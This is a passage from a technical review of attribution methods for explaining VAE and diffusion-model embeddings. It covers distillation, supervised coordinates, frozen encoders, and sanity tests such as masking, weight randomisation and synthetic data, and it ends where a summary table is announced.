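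Matching can undo a reordering but not a rotation. If the original coordinates in the running example are independent with equal variance, each has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with both rotated ones. Every matching is then equally good, and none makes the maps agree. The analyst can instead fit the rotation that brings the two sets of embeddings closest together, and apply it to the attributions as well. For the first coordinate this gives

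((2.12, 2.83) − (−2.12, 2.83))/√2 = (4.24, 0)/√2 = (3, 0)

which is the original attribution of z_1. A flexible alignment can make two embeddings look more alike than they are, so the analyst should fit it on some samples and check it on others.

Alignment only expresses the second run's embedding in the first run's coordinates, which may be no more meaningful than the second's. It is mainly useful for finding out why explanations differ. In the chronic itch study by Zou and colleagues, the gene list changed greatly when they refitted the VAE to resampled data. Encoding the original samples with each refitted model and aligning the embeddings would help to locate the cause. If the aligned embeddings agreed, the instability would come from which genes the encoders and the scoring method rely on. If no alignment made them agree, the models would have learned different embeddings, and there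 would be no reason to expect the same genes.

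## Fixing or supervising the embedding before explaining it

In a VAE, the encoder and generator shape the embedding together, and another training run may produce a different one. A researcher can make the embedding less dependent on the generator and the training run by fixing the coordinates first and fitting an encoder to them, tying chosen coordinates to labels, or training the model in stages and freezing the encoder.

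### Distilling a fixed embedding

Biologists often start with an embedding that has no encoder. t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for drawing cells as points in a plane, compute a position for every cell in the dataset but no function that maps a new cell to a position. An attribution method therefore has nothing to differentiate. Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, supply the missing function by knowledge distillation, in which a network (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another method (the teacher). If z_i is the teacher's position for cell i and f is the student encoder, training minimises

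distillation loss = average over i of ‖f(x_i) − z_i‖²

The positions z_i stay fixed, so the encoder doesn't need to adapt to a generator that changes during training. Afterwards, Jung and colleagues attribute each coordinate of f(x) to the genes, mostly with Integrated Gradients, and add up the absolute scores over the coordinates to get one score per gene.

This sum can rank genes differently depending on the angle of the t-SNE plot, even though rotating the plot doesn't change the distances between its points. Suppose gene A has scores of (3, 0) for the two coordinates and gene B has (2, 2). The sums are 3 for A and 4 for B, so B ranks first. If we rotate the plot by 45 degrees, A's scores become 2.12 and 2.12 in size, and B's become 2.83 and 0. The sums are then 4.24 for A and 2.83 for B, so A ranks first. The square root of the summed squares would be 3 for A and 2.83 for B at every angle.

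The decoder is optional. Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, train one together with the encoder and minimise

λ · distillation loss + reconstruction error

They choose λ large enough to push the distillation loss below a preset threshold near zero, and discard runs where the loss stays above it. The decoder then has almost no influence on the coordinates of the training data.

Chang and colleagues are this strict because they use the reconstruction error on new data to measure how much information a plot preserves, for instance when choosing the settings of t-SNE. If the encoder's coordinates differed from the teacher's, the error would reflect both the information the teacher discarded and the student's own mistakes. As a check, they used PCA as the teacher for a linear student. The student's reconstruction error matched PCA's at every embedding length, so the constraint itself added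 no error.

### The case against explaining reconstruction error

An analyst who has a decoder could also attribute the reconstruction error to the input features. Jung and colleagues decided against this because the error depends both on what the embedding preserves and on how well the decoder recovers it.

For the input (3, 4), a decoder that recovers the first feature but always returns 0 for the second gives the reconstruction (3, 0) and a squared error of 16. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole error to the second feature, so the attributions are (0, 16). They are the same whether the encoder discarded this feature, with the single coordinate z = x_1, or stored it perfectly, with z = (x_1, x_2), and the decoder didn't use it. Attributing the embedding's coordinates separates the two cases, because the second feature has no influence on the embedding in the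 first case and gets a score of 4 for z_2 in the second.

The argument applies to someone who wants to know what the embedding depends on. It doesn't count against PAUSE, which divides the error among the coordinates to find out which ones this particular decoder needs. Jung and colleagues also use the error, but to select samples whose attributions should be examined more closely. For example, the decoder reconstructed two of their handwritten 1s as 2s. The encoder had placed both near the 2s, and the attributions highlighted pixels that are typical of a 2.

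### How well the distilled explanations agree with other evidence

Jung and colleagues tested the method on a t-SNE plot of 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. No one knows the correct attributions for such a plot, so they compared theirs with those of two classifiers trained on the digit labels. They used Integrated Gradients to explain the first, a neural network with 98.96% accuracy on test images. For the second, a random forest with 96.88% accuracy, they measured how much each pixel helped separate the classes. The rival methods, BIR and LIMEADE, fit a simple model around each point of the plot. The table gives the average correlations.

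| Explanation of the t-SNE plot | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled encoder alone | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| Distilled encoder with decoder | 0.342 | 0.291 |
| BIR | −0.010 | 0.114 |
| LIMEADE | −0.016 | 0.040 |

The distilled encoders did much better than the competing methods, but their correlation was below 0.4, which is modest. The correlation is also hard to interpret because t-SNE ran without the labels. If the plot arranged the digits by slant or thickness as well as by class, even a faithful explanation would correlate weakly with a classifier's. Jung and colleagues left out a fourth method, which computes gradients of t-SNE itself, because it took 14 hours and returned scores near zero everywhere.

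The encoders in the first two rows both learned to reproduce the same plot, but their attributions agreed with the classifiers to different degrees. The two encoders therefore probably used the pixels differently.

Jung and colleagues admit that a student can match the teacher's coordinates without using the same features. This can happen when features are redundant. If two genes have equal expression in every training cell and the teacher's coordinate is z = x_1, a student that computes z = x_2 has zero distillation loss, but its attributions go to the wrong gene.

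Even with a single feature, a close match in values doesn't guarantee a match in slopes. If the teacher is z = x, the student x + 0.01·sin(100x) differs from it by at most 0.01. But the student's slope, 1 + cos(100x), varies between 0 and 2, so gradient times input can give any score from zero to twice the correct one. Integrated Gradients is accurate to within 0.01 because it averages the slope. With several features, only the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores is guaranteed to be close to the teacher's, and only if the student also matches the teacher at the baseline.

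For t-SNE, even the idea of a correct attribution is doubtful. The method arranges all the cells at once to keep similar ones close, so a cell's position depends on the other cells as well as on its own genes. Jung and colleagues explain one finished plot rather than the procedure that produced it.

In their two gene expression studies, they checked whether the highest-scoring genes were known markers of the cell types. The first study used immune cells from a cancer study, with 6,912 genes. The top ten genes for B cells included *CD79B* and *MS4A1*, two major markers. The top ten for natural killer cells included the standard markers *NKG7* and *GNLY*, although these cells did not occupy a separate region of the plot.

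The second study used 23,800 cells from the mouse brain. The attributions recovered known markers for several types of neuron and for oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, but not consistently for astrocytes, another kind of supporting cell. The decoder also reconstructed astrocytes worse, and Jung and colleagues advise caution when using attributions to annotate poorly reconstructed cells. Using the decoder this way is sensible, but the evidence is a comparison of two cell types. The astrocytes' scores were also so low that the researchers had to combine them by rank instead of size.

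Finding markers shows that the scores are plausible, but it is weaker evidence that they describe the plot. A marker is by definition much more active in one cell type, and Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the gene's distance from the baseline, which tends to give such genes high scores. An ordinary comparison of expression between cell types should find the same genes, and Jung and colleagues warn against replacing that comparison with their method.

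Distillation is less useful for a VAE because it already has an encoder. The analyst can attribute μ_j(x) directly, and a student model would only add its own errors.

### Tying coordinates to known attributes

Distillation keeps the teacher's coordinates, whether or not they have names. With labels, a researcher can decide before training what a coordinate should represent. Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022) did this in *Attri-VAE* with heart MRI scans from healthy people and patients who had had a heart attack. They tied seven of the embedding's 64 coordinates to left ventricle volume, heart muscle volume, wall thickness, ejection fraction (the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat), gender, age and tobacco use.

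The model is a β-VAE with a classifier that predicts from the embedding whether the person has had a heart attack. Its loss includes a further penalty for each attribute. For two people m and n, with attribute values a_m and a_n and values z_m and z_n of the assigned coordinate, the penalty is

| tanh(δ·(z_m − z_n)) − sign(a_m − a_n) |

averaged over all pairs in a training batch. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and Cetin and colleagues set δ to 10. Suppose the ventricles of two people hold 150 and 120 ml, and their coordinates are 0.5 and 0.2. Then tanh(3) is 0.995, the sign is 1, and the penalty is 0.005. If the coordinates were the other way round, it would be 1.995.

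The penalty would also be 0.005 if the volumes were 121 and 120 ml. It depends only on the order of the attribute values, so the coordinate should rise with volume, but not necessarily in proportion to it. An attribution score of 0.3 for such a coordinate can't be converted into millilitres.

Cetin and colleagues trained on 70 people and tested on 30. They measured how well a single coordinate predicts each attribute, where 1 is the best score. The β-VAE has no assigned coordinates, so for each attribute they used the coordinate that shared the most information with it.

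| Attribute | Attri-VAE | Without the classifier | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle volume | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Wall thickness | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ejection fraction | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Gender | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Age | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Tobacco use | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

The large advantage over the β-VAE is expected, because the penalty rewards exactly this. More notably, supervision did little harm to the reconstructions. The mutual information between scan and reconstruction was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary VAE, and Attri-VAE did better on a second measure, which compares the distributions of real and reconstructed scans.

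Cetin and colleagues mapped the attributes by applying Liu and colleagues' attention maps to the seven coordinates. For shape attributes such as ventricle volume, the maps highlighted regions that changed when the researchers varied the coordinate. Some of the texture maps from a second model, tied to measures of shape and texture, were hard to interpret. The researchers judged the maps by eye and caution that such maps have done poorly in tests of localisation and repeatability.

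In the traversals, raising the volume coordinate visibly enlarged the ventricle, but changing the coordinates for age, gender and tobacco use had no visible effect. The generator therefore made little or no use of the age coordinate, even though the encoder had stored age there well enough to predict it with a score of 0.93. An attribution through the encoder could highlight the pixels that indicate age, and a biologist might mistake them for the parts of the image that the coordinate controls.

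In an unsupervised VAE, such a coordinate would tend to collapse. Here the attribute penalty rewards storing the information, so a large divergence no longer shows that the generator uses the coordinate. Cetin and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no attributes are hard to control this way, and that age can't vary while the shape of the heart stays fixed.

### Information without an assigned coordinate

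A scan contains much more than seven attributes. The other 57 coordinates have to encode whatever else the generator needs, such as the position of a scar, and the loss doesn't tie them to named attributes. These 57 coordinates can still mix differently from one training run to the next.

The penalty also doesn't stop the unassigned coordinates from carrying information about the attributes. Suppose z_1 is the ventricle's volume v, and an unassigned coordinate is z_2 = s + v, where s describes a scar. The generator can recover s as z_2 − z_1, so the reconstruction is no less accurate. An attribution of z_2 would highlight both the scar and the pixels that determine the volume.

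Cetin and colleagues measured this leakage with the mutual information gap, which compares how much the most informative and second most informative coordinates reveal about an attribute. The gap was 0.60, far better than the β-VAE's 0.02 but well below the maximum of 1. They conclude that the unassigned coordinates share information with the attributes. An analyst can apply the label-free target to all the unassigned coordinates as a group instead of reading them one by one. In pmVAE, an extra module connected to all genes serves a similar purpose, because its top genes suggest what the named pathways leave out.

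A coordinate can also represent something other than its assigned attribute. If wall thickness and muscle volume rise together in the training data, a coordinate that measures one satisfies the penalty for the other. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that strongly correlated attributes make the coordinates harder to interpret. Such a substitution might show up in new data. Their classifier was right for 93% of the 30 test subjects but only 55% of 40 people from a second dataset. Half of those 40 people were healthy, so 55% is close to guessing. However, the second dataset used a different kind of MRI, so accuracy may have dropped because the images were too unfamiliar.

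### Freezing the autoencoder in latent diffusion

Unlike supervision, staged training changes the timing of joint training rather than its goal. In latent diffusion, as Rombach and colleagues introduced it, the diffusion model starts training only after the autoencoder has been trained and frozen, so training the diffusion model does not change the encoder's attributions. Freezing does not remove the ambiguities described so far, however, because the autoencoder was itself trained jointly.

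Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SpeeDiff*, trained the autoencoder and the diffusion model together on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and let the diffusion loss update the encoder instead of freezing it. The table shows FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.

| Training | FID after 80 epochs |
|---|---|
| Two stages | 13.02 |
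| Together, diffusion loss kept from the encoder | 14.21 |
| Together, diffusion loss updates the encoder | 33.95 |
| The same, with a pixel loss | 5.79 |

Without the pixel loss, the embedding collapsed, with most of its channels barely varying between images. The diffusion model predicted the embeddings almost perfectly, but the decoder could no longer turn those predictions into accurate images.

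A single coordinate shows why this collapse lowers the loss. Let z have variance v across images, and mix it in equal parts with noise ε of variance 1, giving ½z + ½ε. The diffusion model receives the mixture and must predict ε − z. If z and ε are normally distributed, the lowest possible mean squared error is 4v/(v + 1), which is 2 for v = 1 and about 0.04 for v = 0.01. By shrinking the coordinate, the encoder can therefore cut the loss by 98% without the diffusion model learning anything about images. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025) traces the collapse to the same cause, a variance term within the diffusion loss, and reports that the embedding's effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which it varies, fell to nearly 1.

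The pixel loss removes the incentive to shrink the embedding. The diffusion model estimates the clean embedding from the noisy one, the decoder turns the estimate into an image, and the loss compares that image with the original. An embedding that has lost the image's content now has a high loss. Pretraining the encoder may also help. *Latent Diffusion Pretraining for Crystal Property Prediction* (2026) reports stable joint training when the encoder was first trained as part of a VAE, and collapse in a comparison model without this pretraining.

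Once the pixel loss had prevented collapse, joint training also changed the content of the embedding. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses only weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates, to recognise the objects in the images. Its accuracy was 9.45% higher than with a separately trained VAE. Their final model was also aligned with a pretrained image network. When they froze its encoder and decoder and trained a new diffusion model on its embeddings, the FID was 1.73, almost the same as the original model's 1.69. A researcher can therefore train jointly, then freeze the encoder before computing attributions, and still keep the benefits of joint training.

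REPA-E (Leng and colleagues, 2025) also trains both models at the same time, but it keeps the diffusion loss from reaching the encoder. According to *RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026), it does this because the diffusion loss made the embedding's variance collapse. Only an alignment loss reaches the encoder, rewarding embeddings from which the early layers of the diffusion model can predict a pretrained image network's features, even after noise has been added.

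To test which part of REPA-E mattered, Yue and colleagues removed the diffusion objective and kept the prediction of pretrained features from noisy embeddings. They trained a separate text-to-image model on each embedding and scored how well its images matched the prompts. After 32,000 steps, the score was 60.9 for the simplified version, 60.6 for REPA-E and 47.6 for an ordinary VAE. REPA-E's benefit seems to come from the pretrained features, which act as a kind of supervision. This doesn't contradict *SpeeDiff*, where the diffusion loss reached the encoder.

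Yue and colleagues also coloured images by the first three principal components of their embeddings. With the alignment loss, the colours separated objects from the background more clearly than in the ordinary VAE. Their proposed explanation concerns directions in the embedding rather than single coordinates. When signal and noise are mixed equally, the signal is four times as strong as the noise in a direction with variance 4, but only a quarter as strong in one with variance 0.25. Information therefore survives noise better in high-variance directions. This is a reason to attribute the leading principal components of a frozen embedding instead of its separate channels.

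### Encoders that never trained with a generator

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes representation autoencoders (RAEs), which use a frozen, pretrained image network such as DINOv2 as the encoder. Only the decoder is trained, to reconstruct images from the encoder's output. With DINOv2, the reconstructions had an FID of 0.49 (lower is better), compared with 0.62 for SD-VAE, the usual autoencoder in latent diffusion. A linear probe trained on DINOv2's embedding recognised the object in 84.5% of images, compared with 8.0% for one trained on SD-VAE's.

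An attribution of an RAE's embedding is an attribution of DINOv2, so it can't reflect any compromise with a generator. Because DINOv2 is public, two laboratories can also examine the same coordinate and compare their results. The drawback is that there is no longer a short vector to explain. For a 256 × 256 image, SD-VAE's embedding has 4,096 numbers, while DINOv2's has 196,608 (256 positions with 768 numbers each), exactly as many as the image has colour values.

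Some later work keeps the encoder frozen, and some trains it further. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) keeps it frozen and extends the approach to text-to-image generation. *DC-SAE* (2026) also keeps it frozen, but adds a second encoder for local appearance, which the semantic features lack when the embedding has to be much smaller. Like the unassigned coordinates in Attri-VAE, this second encoder holds whatever the first part misses. *UniRA* (2026) starts from a pretrained encoder and trains it further on reconstruction, so attributions made before that training may no longer apply.

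The evidence from all these models is image quality, linear probes and pictures of principal components. It shows that training changed the embeddings, but gives little information about which pixels affect a given coordinate.

### Stable coordinates without a meaning

Freezing the encoder preserves whichever coordinates it happens to have. In the running example, a researcher could freeze z = x or the version rotated by 45 degrees. For every generator trained afterwards, the attribution of z_1 at the input (3, 4) would be (3, 0) with the first encoder and (2.12, 2.83) with the second. Both attributions are stable, and freezing gives no reason to prefer either.

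*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. It combined the last eight layers of a frozen pretrained encoder in two ways, by summing them channel by channel and by mixing all their channels with a fixed random matrix. The reconstructions were almost equally good, with an FID of 0.264 for the sum and 0.268 for the mixture. Each coordinate of the mixture is a random combination of thousands of channels, so it has no meaning of its own, although it is as stable as any other frozen coordinate. Generation was worse with the mixture, with an FID of 3.58 compared with 2.69 for the sum, so the mixture was harder for the diffusion model to learn.

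Freezing the encoder, so that it can't adapt to the generator, doesn't make its explanation agree with the generator's either. In the example with cell size, suppose a researcher freezes z_1 = x_1 − x_2 and fits the best linear generator to z_1 alone. The generator learns the matching pattern, (1, 0), while the encoder's attributions at (5, 2) are still 5 and −2.

A linear probe is a more meaningful target than a single frozen coordinate. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of the coordinates, like the concept score of Brocki and Chung, and is named after that class. With a frozen encoder, the analyst can fit the probe once and use its attributions for every generator built on the same embedding. Like a concept vector, the probe may also pick up unrelated differences, such as water behind boats, and the generator may not use the probe's direction when it draws a boat.

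## Testing whether an attribution of an embedding is right

No dataset has labels showing which features define a given coordinate of a VAE's embedding, because training creates the coordinate and another run may create a different one. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by changing the input, the network or the data and comparing the result with what they would expect if the attribution were correct.

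### Masking the top-scored features

Replacing a high-scoring feature with its baseline value should move the embedding a long way. In the running example, the encoder z = x has label-free scores of 9 and 16 at the input (3, 4). With a baseline of zero, replacing the first feature moves the embedding by 3 and replacing the second moves it by 4, so the scores and the shifts rank the features in the same order.

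Crabbé and van der Schaar ran this test on three encoders, with label-free versions of four methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT. They masked the highest-scoring features, measured how far the embedding moved, and compared this with how far it moved when they masked the same number of features chosen at random.

| Data | Encoder | Length of embedding | Replacement values |
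|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | from a denoising autoencoder | 4 | black |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats, 140 time steps each) | from a recurrent autoencoder | 64 | the average normal heartbeat |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR, which has no generator | 512 | a blurred copy of the image |

SimCLR trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same image similar embeddings, so only the encoders in the first two rows were trained with a generator. On all three datasets, masking the top-scored features moved the embedding much further than masking random ones. The shift grew steeply as the first few features were masked and more slowly after that. Integrated Gradients did best on every dataset.

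The test gives Integrated Gradients an advantage over the plain gradient. For the encoder z = 5·x_1 + x_2 at the input (0, 1), with a black baseline of zero, the plain gradient ranks the first pixel higher because its slope is 5. But this pixel is already black, so masking it changes nothing. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slope by the distance from the baseline and gives the scores (0, 1), which match the effect of masking each pixel. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP also take this distance into account, so the distance can't explain why they did worse.

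Masking random pixels is also a weak comparison on MNIST, because most of the image is black and masking a black pixel has no effect. Masking random pixels within the digit would be a stronger comparison.

The result can also depend on which features the researcher masks together. For the encoder z = x_1 − x_2 at the input (4, 4), masking either feature alone moves z by 4, but masking both leaves it unchanged.

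### Large shifts on unfamiliar inputs

A masked input may look like nothing in the training data, and a large shift may then come from the encoder's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two genes have equal expression in every training cell, and the encoder computes

z = x_1 + 10·(x_1 − x_2)

For every real cell the bracket is zero, so z is the expression level that the genes share. At the input (3, 3), z is 3. Masking the second gene gives (3, 0), which no cell resembles, and raises z by 30, to 33. Masking the first lowers z by 33, to −30. Integrated Gradients agrees with the masking test, scoring the first gene 33 and the second −30. Both methods describe the formula correctly, but they make a term that is zero in every real cell look ten times as important as the shared expression level.

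Bertolini and colleagues measured how attributions change as inputs become less like the training data. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, added increasing amounts of noise to the images, and compared each image's attribution map with the map for pure noise. The noisier the image, the more similar the two maps were, with a rank correlation of 0.988 between the amount of noise and the similarity. Masking with black patches changes an image differently from adding noise, so this result doesn't show how much masking distorts the test.

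In the ECG5000 test, even the unmasked inputs were unlike the autoencoder's training data. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the autoencoder on 2,919 normal heartbeats and tested it only on abnormal ones. They took the replacement values from the average normal heartbeat, so masking probably brought the input closer to the training data. The test may therefore show which time steps made a heartbeat abnormal, but it provides little evidence about attributions for ordinary inputs.

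A researcher can avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model. For the MNIST autoencoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar removed the top-scored pixels from the dataset and trained a new autoencoder on the remaining pixels. Its error rose more than when they removed random pixels. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain this result, because the new encoder was trained on masked images. But retraining measures how much information the pixels carry, which may differ from how much the original encoder used them. For example, if two pixels always match, removing one doesn't raise the new autoencoder's error, even if the original encoder relied on that pixel and ignored the other.

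To test an attribution of the generator, researchers replace coordinates of the embedding instead of pixels and measure the change in the output, as in the imputation benchmark for PAUSE. The altered embedding may combine values that no real input produces, so this test can also give the generator unfamiliar inputs.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct attribution. The researcher computes a saliency map, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't explain what the network learned. They applied the test to image classifiers, randomising the layers cumulatively from the output down and also one at a time.

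The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same. This casts doubt on the Guided Backpropagation maps that Brocki and Chung computed for their VAE. The result is more encouraging for Liu and colleagues' attention maps, which are similar to Grad-CAM, although it comes from classifiers.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether signed or absolute scores were compared. The rank correlation between signed scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. But the absolute scores remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still recognisable after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers.

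Multiplying by the input explains this. Suppose an image has the pixels (0, 0, 4, 4), and the trained weights of the two bright pixels are 1 and −1. Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 4, −4). With random weights of 1 and 1, it gives (0, 0, 4, 4). The signed maps have a correlation of 0, but the absolute maps are identical because both mostly show where the image is bright.

This matters for gene rankings that use absolute values of gradient times input, such as the one Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez computed for brain tumours. Repeating the ranking with random encoder weights would show how much of it comes from expression levels alone. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) offers some reassurance about the DeepSHAP rankings of Withnell and colleagues, because it found that DeepLIFT and its SHAP version do respond to randomisation.

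Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the data by shuffling the labels, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. The network's Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake them for valid explanations. A VAE has no labels to shuffle, but a biologist could shuffle each gene's values among the cells and retrain the model. This keeps each gene's distribution but destroys the relations between genes. Genes that rank high both before and after the shuffle may do so because of their expression level or variance.

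Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the weight test's outcome depends on the images. A digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a trained and an untrained network might both respond to it, and similar maps could both be right. They added a shape to some of the images and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of an untrained network. The plain gradient did the same, so this version of the test did not favour either method.

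Their result shows that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on the weights. But the maps hardly changed on ordinary photographs in the original test, and the result does not make them reliable there. Even passing the test is weak evidence that a map is right, since a map could depend on the weights and still be wrong.

Bertolini and colleagues applied the idea to embeddings by comparing a trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with an untrained one. They explained each network's 512-number embedding without using class labels, and measured how much the map for a real image differed from the map for pure noise. With the plain gradient, this difference distinguished the trained network from the untrained one at every depth. Multiplying the gradient by the layer's activations distinguished them in deep layers but not in early ones, and Grad-CAM did so only in the deepest layers. This is a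 reason to compute attention maps for a VAE at a late encoder layer.

They also randomised single layers and measured how well the network still classified images. Its accuracy was 74.2% with all weights intact and 63.7% with random weights in layer 12, but below 5% for eight of the nine other layers they tested. If a map barely changes when layer 12 is random, the map may still be right, because the network has barely changed. A researcher should measure how much the random weights change the embedding before concluding that the attribution method is at fault. Similarly, a map of μ_j has not failed if it stays the same when only the generator's weights are random, because μ_j does not depend on them.

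### Synthetic data with known factors

In simulated data, the researcher knows which factors produced each feature. A small test could use two independent factors with standard normal distributions and four features:

x_1 = z_1 + z_2 + e_1

x_2 = z_2 + e_2

x_3 = z_1 + e_3

x_4 = e_4

The noise has variance 0.1 in the first two features and 1 in the others. The fourth feature is pure noise. The correct encoder weights for z_1 follow from the earlier formula for the best encoder of a linear generator, and the loadings can be read from the equations.

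| Correct explanation of z_1 | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (loadings) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoder (weights) | 0.72 | −0.66 | 0.14 | 0 |

The encoder uses x_2 to subtract the effect of z_2 from x_1, and it largely ignores x_3 because that feature is noisy.

The researcher first trains the two networks separately, one to predict the features from the known factors and the other to predict the factors from the features. This keeps the meaning of the coordinates fixed. She then attributes z_1 through each network with a baseline of zero, and computes a separate error for each:

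error = Σ_i |score_i − correct score_i| / Σ_i |correct score_i|

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the correct encoder scores equal the weights in the table. Suppose a method returns the scores (1, 0, 1, 0). Their error is 0 as an explanation of the generator at z_1 = 1, but 1.18 as an explanation of the encoder, which is worse than the error of 1 from scoring every feature zero. If the researcher counted as correct only the features that z_1 generates, she would accept these scores for the encoder and reject the right ones.

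Most attribution methods agree on linear networks, so the test also needs a nonlinear feature, such as x_5 = z_1·z_2 + e_5. The simulation still gives the correct answer for the generator. For example, raising z_1 from 0 to 1 while z_2 stays at 2 raises x_5 by 2. The formula for the encoder no longer holds, but x_4 contains no information about either factor. If changing x_4 doesn't change the encoder's output, x_4's score should be zero.

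Finally, the researcher trains the encoder and decoder of a VAE together on the same data, aligns the VAE's coordinates with the known factors, and repeats the attributions. If the errors are small for the separately trained networks but large for the VAE, the attribution method is probably not the cause. The VAE may have learned coordinates that differ from the known factors, which is quite possible here because the loadings of z_1 and z_2 are not perpendicular.

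Existing datasets with known factors are less suitable for testing the encoder. In dSprites, the researcher knows the position and size of each shape but not which pixels an encoder should use to measure them. Yona and Greenfeld's images with two objects suggest a better design, because the network must use a known one of the two to reach high accuracy. For a VAE, the researcher could draw two objects in separate places and look for a coordinate that responds to changes in only one of them. A correct map of that coordinate should be blank on the other object.

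A method that passes on five simulated features could still fail on 20,000 real genes, many of which are redundant. Failing the simulation is more informative than passing it, because real data are unlikely to be easier.

### Agreement with markers and supervised models

Biologists often check whether the top genes for a coordinate include known markers, and Jung and colleagues compared their attributions of a t-SNE plot with those of supervised classifiers. These comparisons test whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it fits what people already believe. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes, whether or not it is plausible.

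An untrained encoder can pass a marker test. Suppose a cell expresses two marker genes at levels 8 and 6 and every other gene at level 1 or below. If the encoder's random weights are between 0.5 and 1.5 in size, gradient times input gives each marker an absolute score of at least 3 and every other gene at most 1.5, so the markers rank first. The same effect could explain part of the improvement that Withnell and colleagues got from multiplying the plain gradient by the input.

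Images have a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. A doctor who judged the maps by eye might approve of the edge detector's picture, even though it doesn't depend on the model.

Comparing an attribution map with what an expert expects can lead the expert to reject a correct map. If an encoder recognises a disease from a label printed on the X-ray, a correct map highlights the label. A radiologist who expects the lungs to be highlighted would give this map a low score and prefer a wrong map that highlights them.

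Running the same comparison on an untrained encoder would make agreement with markers more informative. If the trained encoder recovers many more markers than the untrained one, training must account for some of the agreement. The attribution could still credit a marker when the encoder relies on another gene with similar expression.

### Faults that attribution has found

We can test a surprising explanation by its consequences. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used attribution to look for models that give the right answer for a similarly bad reason. The study has appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, but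 the figures here are from the August 2024 preprint.

In one case, Kauffmann and colleagues studied PubMedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from a large American collection with 535 from a smaller one on GitHub, 342 of which showed COVID-19. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to images with and without COVID-19. BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 images had similar embeddings because of text printed on both.

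The classifier made no mistakes on the American images, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the healthy people in the GitHub collection. This fits the explanation, since text can show which collection an image comes from but not who is ill. But the test set contained only 25 such people, so 40% is about ten errors. The collections also differ in ways other than their text.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is stronger because the researchers changed the suspected feature. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. The researchers inserted a logo into every test image, so that the logo no longer distinguished the types of truck. As the attribution predicted, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy with the logos returned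 to 85.0%, also as predicted.

The similarities between pictures of fish came from the people in them. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained to recognise altered copies of the same image, were the most affected. When the researchers kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. They trace this reliance on people to training on cropped images, where a person at the centre is enough to match two crops.

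The study also examined defect detectors on five categories of MVTec-AD. One of them, D2Neighbors, scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance from normal training images. Attribution showed that it relied partly on fine, high-frequency detail unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to a better downsizing method, which smooths this detail, D2Neighbors missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the input first kept the score at 0.93 with the new downsizing method.

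None of the study's models generates data. BIFOLD describes CLIP as a possible starting point for generative tasks, such as producing text from an image, but CLIP has no generator. D2Neighbors has no embedding either. The researchers attribute the faults mainly to how the models are built and trained, so a VAE may not have the same faults.

A VAE could still encode printed text, because leaving out bright letters can add more to the reconstruction error than leaving out a faint shadow on the lung. To test whether it does, a researcher could paste text into an X-ray, check whether the embedding moves as the attribution predicts, and then check whether moving the embedding in that direction makes the generator draw text.

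Brocki and Chung's pasted squares were a test of this kind, although they found a fault in the maps, not in the embedding. A search for faults confirms only the explanations that lead to a successful prediction and leaves the method's other maps unchecked.

### Matching the test to the claim

The table lists what a successful result supports.

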